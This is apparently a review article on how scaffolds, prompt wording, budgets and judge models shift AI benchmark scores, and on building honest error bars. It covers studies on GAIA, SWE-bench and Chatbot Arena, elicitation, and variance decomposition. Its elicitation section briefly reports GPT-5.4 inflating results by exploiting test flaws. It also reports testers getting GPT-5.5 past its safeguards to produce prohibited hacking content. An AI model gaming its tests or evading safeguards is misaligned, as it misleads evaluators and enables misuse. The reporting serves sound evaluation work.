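Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a more extreme version of the same pattern. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 with three open scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures with both models. For example, runs with OpenCode tended to idle or run out of time, while runs with OpenHands-SDK tended to reach the turn limit or fail at checking the work.

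Vats and Golev's result is weaker evidence of a small effect on accuracy than the SWE-Bench Pro V2 result. On 50 tasks, a gap of 8 points is a difference of four tasks. If two scaffolds gave different results on ten of the 50, the standard error of the difference would be about √10/50, or 6.3 points. Most of their 95% intervals included zero, but intervals that wide could also include a difference of ten points.

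### A controlled comparison on general tasks

GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted every question three times. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to cherry-pick results.

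ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model serves as a planner that divides up the task, an actor that carries out the parts and a rater that reviews progress. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out.

Anthropic's API returned an error code that the company's own software library could not read, which ended many attempts by the Claude models, mostly under the two planning scaffolds. Starace therefore calculated accuracy both counting these attempts as failures and leaving them out. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

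| Model | Level 1, faults left out | Level 2, faults left out | Level 2, faults as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The study's main result is a 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Leaving out the faulty attempts is reasonable, since the model didn't cause the fault. But the fault occurred when the agent tried to fetch a web page, so the missing attempts may include more questions that depended on awkward web pages. If those questions were harder, leaving them out inflated the planning scaffolds' scores, and the true gap could be between 14 and 28 points.

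ReAct also used different tools: it had an interactive web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. The 28 points therefore combine the effects of tools and planning. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the work is organized. That effect can vary a good deal between models. Gemini scored 75.2% on Level 2 with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 86.0% with planner-then-executor, while GPT-5.5's two scores on Level 1 were 84.3% and 84.9%.

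Very small gaps in the table need some caution. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and noise alone produces a positive one. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may therefore be mostly noise, even though its interval excludes zero.

Starace also tested whether scaffolds help some models more than others. He fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the scaffold, the language model, the difficulty level and the question, then measured how much the predictions improved when each language model could have its own scaffold effects. If all five models had benefited equally, the test statistic would have been about 8 on average. It was 122 with the faulty attempts left out and 83 with them counted as failures. The result probably looks more certain than it is, because the test treats three attempts by one model at the same question as independent once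 the question's difficulty is known. But even a third of the lower figure would be statistically significant, so the evidence that scaffolds help some models more than others is strong.

Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Within the Claude family, the gap on Level 1 shrank from 25 to 13 to 3 points as the models became more capable, but on Level 2 it did not shrink. On the harder questions, the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct for all three Claude models when Starace excluded the faults, but its advantages for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were within the noise.

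The planning scaffolds also used fewer steps. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. When a tool returned an error, the agent still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct and in more than half with the other two. The scaffolds' different tools may also explain some of these gaps.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

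Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the agent scaffold often moves scores when tasks are long and the models are of similar strength. Part of their argument is theoretical. A model's only input is the context that the scaffold builds, so nothing carries over between steps unless the scaffold puts it back in. The scaffold therefore strongly affects whether relevant information stays in the context and how quickly the agent gets feedback about a mistake. They conclude that a better model can't make up for a scaffold that lacks this feedback.

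This explains why a scaffold can affect scores, but not by how much. Two models may respond very differently to the same error message, and a stronger model needs fewer corrections. The theory also gives no reason to expect that widely used scaffolds differ greatly in the feedback they provide.

The experimental evidence comes from testing three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks and could not shorten the context. The improved one added retries and context compression, and the full one also added several kinds of checks and the ability to return to an earlier state.

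| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The researchers calculated two averages:

scaffold variance = variance of a model's scores across scaffolds, averaged over models

model variance = variance of the scores under a scaffold across models, averaged over scaffolds.

The scaffold variance was 18.5 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the comparison variance of 2.4. Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't claim that this ratio holds everywhere.

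The ratio is high partly because of which models and scaffolds they chose. The models were close together on a public coding leaderboard, which kept the model variance low, and the scaffolds ranged from deliberately bare to elaborate, which raised the scaffold variance.

The model variance may be entirely noise. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 had a standard deviation between runs of 1.1 points on 500 tasks, at a similar average score. On 100 tasks the standard deviation would be √5 times larger, or about 2.5 points, and averaging two runs would reduce it to 1.7. Three equally good models would then show an average variance of about 1.7² × 2/3, or 2.0, close to the observed 2.4. The factor of 2/3 arises because the variance is measured around the average of only three scores. Dividing by a number that is mostly noise gives a ratio with little meaning. The scaffold variance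 is too large to dismiss as noise, and the gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold are probably real.

Wang and colleagues provide a broader test. They ran five open models with five existing scaffolds, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw, on all 107 of their medical tasks. Each combination had three runs. They divided the variance in average scores into four parts and averaged the shares over four types of task:

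| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Scaffold | 12% |
| Interaction between model and scaffold | 12% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 18% |

The interaction is the variation that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute it to the scaffold when they state their claim, but it belongs equally to the model and the scaffold. Even if we attribute all of it to the scaffold here, the model still accounts for more than twice as much variation as the scaffold.

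Using the same definitions, Wang and colleagues also found that the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance was below 1 for every type of task, from 0.18 on clinical calculations to 0.64 on questions about long patient histories. With only three of the five models, the ratio for patient histories rose to 1.45. Whether the scaffold or the model affects scores more therefore depends on which models are compared, and adding one much weaker model can reverse the result.

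SWE-Bench Pro V2 reports a similar result. The best and worst of the three models differed by 6.1 to 12.5 points on the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold for a given model made a difference of 0.9 to 7.5 points.

So the claim holds in some comparisons, mainly between models that are nearly equal, but not in general. Limiting it to similar models also makes it partly true by definition, because any scaffold effect will look large next to a model difference that researchers chose to be small. The limited claim still matters in practice, since leaderboard readers often compare leading models a few points apart, and a difference in scaffolds could easily produce a gap of that size. This doesn't settle whether scaffolds change the order of a whole leaderboard.

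### Why the studies disagree

The largest gaps tend to occur when a scaffold lacks something the task needs or is hard for the model to use. Gaps between established coding scaffolds are usually smaller. A simple scaffold can still score well. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, mini-swe-agent, which has a single tool, matched or beat Pi for two of the three models.

Many poor results come from runs that never produce an answer. Wang and colleagues measured how often each scaffold led to an answer on the calculation and patient-history tasks, then compared scores on the questions that every scaffold answered. The share of attempts with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. With the scaffold ZeroClaw, Qwen3.6-35B reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations. On the questions that every scaffold answered, average scores differed by only 2 to 6 points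 in eight of the ten comparisons. A scaffold that prevents unanswered runs can therefore raise the score a lot without improving the model's reasoning.

Limits on time, steps and context may also explain why some scaffolds change accuracy and others change only cost. Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task, while Dan and colleagues set no step limit in their comparison and gave each model a million-token context window. An inefficient scaffold that runs out of steps and fails under a tight limit may finish the task under a generous one, using more tokens. Nobody has tested this by running the same scaffolds under both kinds of limit.

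Evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds affect weaker models more, as Epoch AI says they do. Inkling had the lowest scores and the largest spread of the three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and the weaker models on ComtradeBench failed completely once the scaffold stopped doing the work for them. But Claude Opus 4.7 had one of the largest gaps on GAIA's harder questions. How hard the tasks are for a particular model may be a more useful guide than the model's strength. Opus's scores were similar across scaffolds on Level 1, where it needed little help, but varied widely on Level 2. Scaffolds may matter most on tasks that a model can solve, but not reliably, which would also fit Devstral-2's results with R2E-Gym.

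Even with the same models and scaffolds, the scaffold's effect on scores depends on the type of task. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the scaffold alone accounted for 25% of the variance in scores on questions about patient histories too long to fit in the context at once, but an average of 12% across all four types of task. Results from coding benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to browser work or research in long documents.

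Some apparent scaffold effects are probably noise. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench with the four scaffolds that come with it. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by 26.7 points. But each score came from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to four tasks. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success regardless of the scaffold, each score would have a standard deviation of 12.9 points, and the best and worst of four would differ by about 27 points on average. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which reduces the noise, but 26.7 points is the largest gap among three models, and selecting the largest raises the gap expected from chance. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found no statistically significant differences and present the result only as a rough estimate.

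Published leaderboard scores are also hard to compare, because nobody designed them as an experiment. A developer may spend months adapting a scaffold to its own model, while an independent tester runs the same model with a standard one. The two scores may also differ in reasoning effort, time limits, software version and number of attempts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that such data can't show which part of a scaffold causes a gap. Published examples are also likely to be the striking ones, and figures such as Epoch AI's "up to" 15 points are maximums. To measure the effect of switching between two particular scaffolds, an evaluator has to run the same model with both.

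## Should a score describe the average, the best or the worst setting?

An evaluator who tests one model under several templates or scaffolds gets several scores and has to decide which to report. Suppose two hypothetical models take the same benchmark with five prompt templates:

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Template 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 74% | 70% | 52% | 46% | 64% |
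| B | 70% | 69% | 68% | 67% | 66% | 68% |

Model A is the better choice for a company that can use template 1 every time. Model B is better on average, and its lowest score is 20 points higher than Model A's.

### What different readers need

A company buying a finished product, such as a coding assistant, needs to know how that product's fixed combination of model and scaffold scores on tasks like the company's own. An average over other scaffolds would describe products the company isn't buying.

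A researcher comparing underlying models wants to find differences that would persist if someone else had set up the test. An average over reasonable settings suits this purpose, but it is harder to measure well. Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of agent benchmarks, meaning the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed model–scaffold systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. The figures for models are rough because many benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. Even so, a leaderboard that helps a buyer choose between systems can be a poor guide to which model is stronger.

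Someone assessing dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, needs to know what the model can do in a set-up where it performs well. Attackers will look for prompts and tools that work, so a low average over careless set-ups would be falsely reassuring.

Chatbot users usually write a question in their own words, without knowing which wording works best. Over many questions, their success rate is roughly the average over the wordings people use. Performance with poor wordings matters more when each failure has serious consequences, or when an app's developer writes one template that every user has to use.

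### Metrics for several templates

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art*, proposed metrics for some of these purposes. If a model's score with template i is ε(i), and the evaluator has n templates, then

MaxP = the largest of ε(1), …, ε(n)

AvgP = (ε(1) + … + ε(n)) / n

Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)

CPS = Sat × MaxP.

Maximum performance (MaxP) is for developers who build an application around one prompt template and can search for a good one. Average performance (AvgP) is for developers of language models, and Mizrahi and colleagues think these developers should report it as standard when they present a new model. Saturation (Sat) is close to 1 when the average is almost as good as the best. The combined performance score (CPS) is for choosing a model to serve many applications, where both a high peak and steady results are useful.

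| Model | MaxP | AvgP | Sat | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

CPS can fall when a model does better on its best template. If AvgP stays at 0.50 while MaxP rises from 0.75 to 0.95, CPS falls from 0.56 to 0.52. The lower score makes little sense for anyone who can use that template. Reporting MaxP and AvgP separately avoids the problem.

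The choice of metric made a large difference to the study's results. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 16 open models on simple language tasks and harder reasoning tasks, using more than 200 rewordings of each task's instruction on average. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first on MaxP at 74% but averaged only 17% and 15%. On most tasks, the three best models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the three best by MaxP or AvgP.

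The models are old, and programs marked the answers, so some of the very low scores may come from answers in an unexpected format. Even so, a published score from one template may be neither an average nor a maximum. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the original instruction beat the estimated average in 72.5% of cases, but better wordings usually existed.

None of these metrics directly describes performance on the worst templates. The lowest score over all templates does, but like the spread, it depends on how many templates the evaluator tries. A low percentile, such as the 10th, is steadier. The 10th percentile is the score that 90% of templates reach or exceed, and methods such as PromptEval can estimate it without running every template on every item. Both measures differ from Thakur and colleagues' worst-case score, which takes the worst wording separately for each problem.

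### When templates are interchangeable

An average over templates is meaningful only if the templates are alternative versions of the same test, so that before seeing any results, the evaluator has no reason to expect one to score higher than another. Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*. It lets the evaluator treat the chosen templates as random draws from a larger population of templates, and therefore calculate an error bar that includes variation from prompt wording.

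Messing requires all prompt variants to have the same

- task or marking rubric
- benchmark content
- answer format
- level of reasoning
- scoring method.

"Which option is correct?" and "Choose the right answer" meet these conditions if the templates are otherwise identical. Adding "Think step by step" (chain-of-thought prompting) usually violates them. A model that must answer a mathematics problem immediately can't write out its working, so the two templates may measure different abilities.

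An average over both direct-answer templates and templates that ask for reasoning first is hard to interpret. Suppose a model scores 60% whenever it answers directly and 80% whenever it reasons first. Two templates of each kind give an average of 70%, while one direct template and three with reasoning give 75%. The average depends on how many of each kind the evaluator happened to write, and the 20-point gap would look like extreme sensitivity to wording. It is clearer to report the two scores separately, each averaged over several wordings.

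Changing the answer format can also change the difficulty of the test. A model that guesses among four options will be right 25% of the time, but it will almost never guess a correct free-text answer, so multiple-choice and free-text scores belong in separate rows of a results table.

Different budgets are not exchangeable, because the evaluator expects more time or tokens to help. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, cites a UK government test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Messing compares temperature to the dose of a drug, and the comparison also fits budgets. An average over doses would be of little use to a doctor, who would want to know the effect at each dose. Evaluators can likewise report the score at each budget.

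It is less clear whether scaffolds are interchangeable. Messing counts different scaffolds as prompt variants, while Hardy and colleagues treat them as a sample of the scaffolds in current use. Both approaches are reasonable for scaffolds with similar tools and limits, but harder to defend for a comparison such as Starace's. Only one scaffold in that comparison had an interactive web browser, and an evaluator could have predicted that this would affect web research. When Messing estimated the effect of scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, he used only results with matching settings.

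Small sets of templates need careful checking by hand, because a bad template has much more influence among five than among 200. Messing's MMLU experiment had only five, and the one faulty template would have dominated the result. Bad templates mattered less when Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model write the rewordings. Human annotators accepted 90% of them for one benchmark and 84% for another, and putting the rejected ones back hardly changed the ranking of models on any of the metrics, apart from one task whose scoring program seemed to be faulty.

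### Looking for a model's full ability

*Elicitation* is the search for settings under which a model shows its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes several techniques, including writing prompts that encourage planning, giving the model tools such as a command line, and generating several answers and picking the best. More elaborate methods place the model in a scaffold or have several copies of it criticize each other's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

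Even a thorough search covers only some of the possible set-ups. If the best set-up an evaluator finds lets a model solve 40% of a set of tasks, that score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone else may find a better set-up. A model that fails a task in every set-up the evaluator tried might still succeed in another. OpenAI reports, for instance, that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold shortened old context while keeping the information relevant to the task. A team whose scaffold lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

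In the UK test of hacking skills, performance was still improving at the largest budget, 100 million tokens. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe such a result as performance with that scaffold and budget, and to say that it is only a lower bound.

The guide recommends different set-ups for three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Recommended set-up |
|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would have |
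| One system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| Safeguards withstand misuse | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget |

OpenAI gives METR, an organization that tests frontier models, as an example of the second approach. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It uses the same tasks, scoring method and small group of scaffolds for all the models in a batch, and it retested models after changing its tasks and software. This makes the results comparable, but the scores can understate what a model could do if the standard scaffold lacks something the model needs.

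The advice is sensible, although OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models. It suggests its own coding scaffold, Codex, as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents, but Codex may suit OpenAI's models better than others. Evaluators could instead search for a good set-up for each model, putting the same effort into each. This shows which model does best after tuning, and OpenAI recommends labelling it as a comparison of systems.

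In tests of safeguards, the worst setting for the defender is the one that works best for an attacker. UK testers found a way to make GPT-5.5 produce prohibited hacking content, then used Codex to build a scaffold that applied the same method throughout long tasks. Averaging scores over ordinary prompts would have revealed little about this risk.

Stronger elicitation can make a result less realistic. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power. If the concern is an amateur with a laptop, a result that needs a team of engineers and a very large budget overstates the immediate danger. Evaluators therefore need to say whose resources they are imitating. They can also estimate what a successful attack would cost. If an attack works in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, one success costs $1,000 on average, which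 many attackers could afford.

A high score is a lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine. OpenAI describes a METR test of GPT-5.4 that first suggested the model could handle tasks of about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting them. Luck can also push a score above a model's true ability, and this effect grows with the number of settings an evaluator tries.

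### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose ten templates are equally good, so that the model's true score is 60% with each. The measured scores will still differ by chance. If the evaluator reports only the highest, it will probably be above 60%, even though no template is better than the others. Messing gives the expected gain as

expected gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where K is the number of settings, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score, and Z₁ to Z_K are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten settings, the expected maximum is 1.54. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the gain from luck is therefore 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6 points.

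| Settings tried | Expected maximum of the draws | Expected gain if σ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points |

Trying five settings produces more than half the gain from trying 27, so even a little undisclosed tuning can matter.

In practice, some settings are better than others, and the highest score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose the true scores of ten templates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the noise again has a standard deviation of 3, and both are normally distributed. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and the best will be about 1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points above the average. About 4.9 points of that gain (4²/5², or 64%) are a real improvement, and the other 2.8 will probably disappear in a new test.

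Rerunning the best-scoring template on the same items removes only part of the luck from its score. The template may suit those items by coincidence, for instance because its wording clarifies a few ambiguous questions. That advantage will reappear in every rerun but not on new items.

The problem also affects the study that introduced MaxP, in which Mizrahi and colleagues compared more than 200 rewordings on 100 items per task. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each item, its score on 100 items has a standard deviation of 5 points. If all the rewordings were equally good and the errors were independent, the best of 200 would score about 14 points above the average. That is far too small to explain a gap between 74% and 17%, but smaller gaps between MaxP and AvgP could be mostly due to chance.

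### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also benefit from luck by submitting several versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models using people's votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

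Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they used these models to test the effect. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a company could have published the higher rating and withdrawn the lower one. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, a gap that may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

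Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Their simulated variants also differed in true skill, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model. That part is legitimate if a company then releases the same model.

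Messing estimated how much a developer who submits 27 variants would gain from noise alone. He used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena and compared human votes with two ways of having language models pick the winner. He then projected the results to 3,464 votes per model, the median number a model has when it first appears on the live leaderboard. The table gives the expected gain in Elo points.

| Who decides each match | Estimate from the 4,676 matches | Projection to 3,464 votes per model |
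|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judge models with five prompts, averaged | 32 | 7 |

The estimates in the middle column are high partly because the sample had a median of only 163 matches per model. The 56 points highlighted in Messing's summary apply to a hypothetical leaderboard with a single judge model and few matches. The most relevant figure for the real leaderboard is the projected 10 points for human voters. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of matches, a small advantage that could still decide the order of two closely matched models.

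More matches help much less when one judge with one prompt decides them all. They average out the luck of which questions and voters a model gets, but not the judge's preferences or the effect of its prompt, which are the same in every match. A developer who tries enough variants can find one that happens to score well with that judge. Averaging over several judges and prompts makes this harder.

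### Choosing settings on separate items

Evaluators can avoid most of this inflation by choosing the setting on one group of items and measuring the score on another. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this for MaxP. With a benchmark of 500 items, an evaluator could

1. set aside 400 items at random
2. try all ten templates on the other 100
3. pick the template with the highest score
4. run that template once on the 400 items and report the result.

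Luck on the first 100 items may lead the evaluator to pick a template that isn't the best, but it can't raise the score on the other 400, so the reported score is a fair estimate for the chosen template. At a score of 60%, its standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 2.2 points on all 500 items. This small increase is worth accepting because scoring on separate items removes a bias that could be larger than either standard error.

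The group of items used to choose the template and the group used for the final test should contain similar kinds of items, since a template that works well for algebra may not be the best for geometry. Questions about the same passage should go in the same group, or the evaluator will choose the template using near-copies of the final test questions. The AI Security Institute's checklist for elicitation experiments covers both leaks between the two groups and differences in their content.

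Splitting is less practical for a test with 30 problems. An evaluator can instead choose the setting on another set of similar problems, such as an older edition of the same competition. The evaluator can also divide the items into two halves, choose a template on each half, and test it on the other. The average of the two results uses every item, but it measures the process of choosing a template rather than any one template, because a different template may score best on each half.

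The same approach works for scaffolds, temperatures and whole agents, and it makes the lower bound from elicitation more trustworthy. The measured score still has ordinary sampling error, so the lower end of its confidence interval is a safer bound than the score.

For leaderboards, Singh and colleagues recommend that organizers publish the score of every submitted variant and limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three. Readers could then see how many variants were tested to get the top score. Evaluators who tune their own prompts can likewise report how many settings they tried. They also have to wait until they have chosen a setting before testing on the reserved items. If an evaluator gets a disappointing score on those 400 items and then tests another template on them, the evaluator is using them to choose the template.

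## How can these factors be included in the error bar?

To include the choice of prompt in the standard error, an evaluator needs results from several prompts and a way to separate the effect of the prompt from the effects of the test items and chance. Psychologists developed such a method, called *generalizability theory*, for tests scored by human raters, and several researchers now apply versions of it to language models.

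### The parts of a score

Suppose an evaluator runs N items under each of V interchangeable prompts and repeats every combination R times. The mark for a single answer is then the sum of five parts:

mark = overall mean + item + prompt + item×prompt + residual.

The overall mean is the model's average mark over all the items and prompts that the evaluator might have used. The item part is positive for an easy item and negative for a hard one. The prompt part is a *main effect*, the amount by which a prompt raises or lowers marks on all items alike. The item×prompt part is an *interaction*, which is positive when a prompt suits a particular item, for example by clearing up an ambiguity in it. The residual is the random variation in marks when the model answers the same item under the same prompt more than once.

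Each part except the overall mean varies around zero with its own variance, called a *variance component* and written σ². If the parts are independent, their variances add. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws, so it only remains to count them. The score contains N draws of the item part, V of the prompt part, NV of the interaction and NVR of the residual:

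Var(score) = σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_item×prompt/(NV) + σ²_residual/(NVR).

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Adding items shrinks every term except σ²_prompt/V. With a single prompt, every item shares the same prompt effect, so adding items doesn't average it out.

### A worked example

Take a hypothetical model that solves about 60% of items, with components of 0.15 for items, 0.0004 for prompts, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.06 for the residual. The prompt component looks negligible, but its square root is 0.02, so a typical prompt moves the score by about 2 points. With 500 items, one prompt and one run,

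Var(score) = 0.15/500 + 0.0004/1 + 0.03/500 + 0.06/500 = 0.00088,

which gives a standard error of 3.0 points. The usual formula gives √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points. It picks up the item, interaction and residual parts, which make marks differ from one item to the next, but not the prompt effect, which is the same for every item.

| Items | Prompts | Answers needed | Usual standard error | Full standard error |
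|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 8, one per item | 500 | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 8, all on every item | 4,000 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |

With 10,000 items and one prompt, the usual error bar is about a quarter of the correct size. A 95% interval should have 95% *coverage*, meaning that it contains the true value in 95% of repetitions. If the evaluator repeated this test many times with a newly chosen prompt each time, the usual interval would contain the overall mean 85% of the time with 500 items but only 36% of the time with 10,000, even though the larger test gives a better estimate.

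In the third row, the evaluator assigns each item at random to one of eight prompts, so that each prompt handles 62 or 63 items. Every item now meets only one prompt, which means that the interaction and residual terms are divided by 500 instead of 4,000:

Var(score) = 0.15/500 + 0.0004/8 + 0.03/500 + 0.06/500 = 0.00053.

The standard error falls from 3.0 to 2.3 points with the same number of answers. The only extra work is writing and checking seven more templates.

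### Estimating the components

Spreading prompts over the items makes the score more precise but doesn't show much about how much the prompts matter. Each prompt's average comes from a different set of about 62 items, and the variation between items alone gives that average a standard deviation of 6.2 points, which hides a prompt effect of 2 points. To measure the variance components, the evaluator needs a pilot that runs the same items under every prompt and repeats some of the runs.

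The residual component comes from repeated runs of the same item under the same prompt. The interaction shows up as gaps between prompts that change from item to item by more than the residual can explain. For the prompt component, the evaluator calculates each prompt's average score and looks at how much those averages vary. Some of that variation is chance. With 500 items and one run per prompt, the expected variance among the averages is

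0.0004 + 0.03/500 + 0.06/500 = 0.00058,

so the prompts would appear to have a standard deviation of 2.4 points when the real figure is 2.0. On 50 items it would appear to be 4.7 points. An evaluator who skips the subtraction will therefore find that models are very sensitive to prompts on short tests, whether or not they are.

In practice, software estimates all the components together. Messing uses restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method for this kind of model, and recommends a small pilot that varies the factors that change in actual use. An evaluator who can run only one prompt in the main test could still add a prompt component estimated from a pilot on a similar benchmark. This is better than assuming the component is zero, but the estimate may be far off because prompt sensitivity differs so much between models and tasks.

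### Adding scaffolds and judges

Every further factor brings a main effect and its own interactions. With S scaffolds, the variance of the score gains the terms

σ²_scaffold/S + σ²_item×scaffold/(NS),

and with J judges, which have prompts of their own, it gains

σ²_judge/J + σ²_item×judge/(NJ) + σ²_prompt×judge/(VJ).

The first term in each line behaves like the prompt term, so additional items do nothing to reduce it.

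Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, shows how large the judge terms can be. He gave 36 prompts to four models and dropped three refusals. Three judge models then rated each of the remaining 141 responses as safe or unsafe. The table breaks down the variance of the overall safety score.

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% |
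| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item×judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt×judge | 12.4% |
| Every other source | Less than 5% each |

The judges agreed on most responses, since 94% of the ratings were "safe". They disagreed over borderline cases, such as whether a refusal went far enough. Together, the three judge terms made up 73% of the variance. Their share was between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge, so the result did not depend on one unusual model. In this test and a second one on political texts, the ordinary standard error was 53–70% smaller than the full one, which makes the full error bar about two to three times as wide.

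A judge whose average is far from the others' may need recalibrating, and a large item×judge term is a reason to reread the disputed cases. The decomposition cannot show which judge is right. Finding that out requires human labels or items with known answers.

Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six scaffolds. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. For a hypothetical model that solves 60% of the tasks with one attempt each, including the interaction raises the standard error from 5.2 points to 6.3. With 890 tasks, it would raise the standard error from 1.6 points to 3.9. The larger figures still leave out any effect that a scaffold has on all models alike. That effect cancels when two models are compared under the same scaffold, but it belongs in the error bar of a single model's score if the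 score is meant to hold across scaffolds.

### Why published shares disagree

Depending on the study, prompts or scaffolds account for half, about 3% or less than 1% of the variance in results. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies calculated these shares from different totals. The table gives three sets of shares for the hypothetical model above, all calculated from the same four components.

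| Component | Share of the variance of single marks | Share of the variance of the score, 500 items, one prompt | Share of the variance of the score, 10,000 items, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 62% | 34% | 4% |
| Prompt | 0.2% | 45% | 94% |
| Item×prompt | 12% | 7% | 1% |
| Residual | 25% | 14% | 1% |

The prompt's share is 0.2%, 45% or 94%, although the model and its sensitivity are the same throughout.

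The Brittlebench figure of about half for most open models (Romanou and colleagues) is a share of the variance of single marks, including the interaction and the residual. The same calculation for the hypothetical model gives (0.0004 + 0.03 + 0.06)/0.2404, or 38%. Nearly all of that 38% comes from answers that flip in both directions and largely cancel in the score.

Their shares also vary between benchmarks, from more than half on MMLU and GPQA to less than half on the other four multiple-choice tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have reached similar levels of knowledge on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in robustness. Guessing could produce the same pattern on a hard test like GPQA, because almost any disturbance can change a guessed answer.

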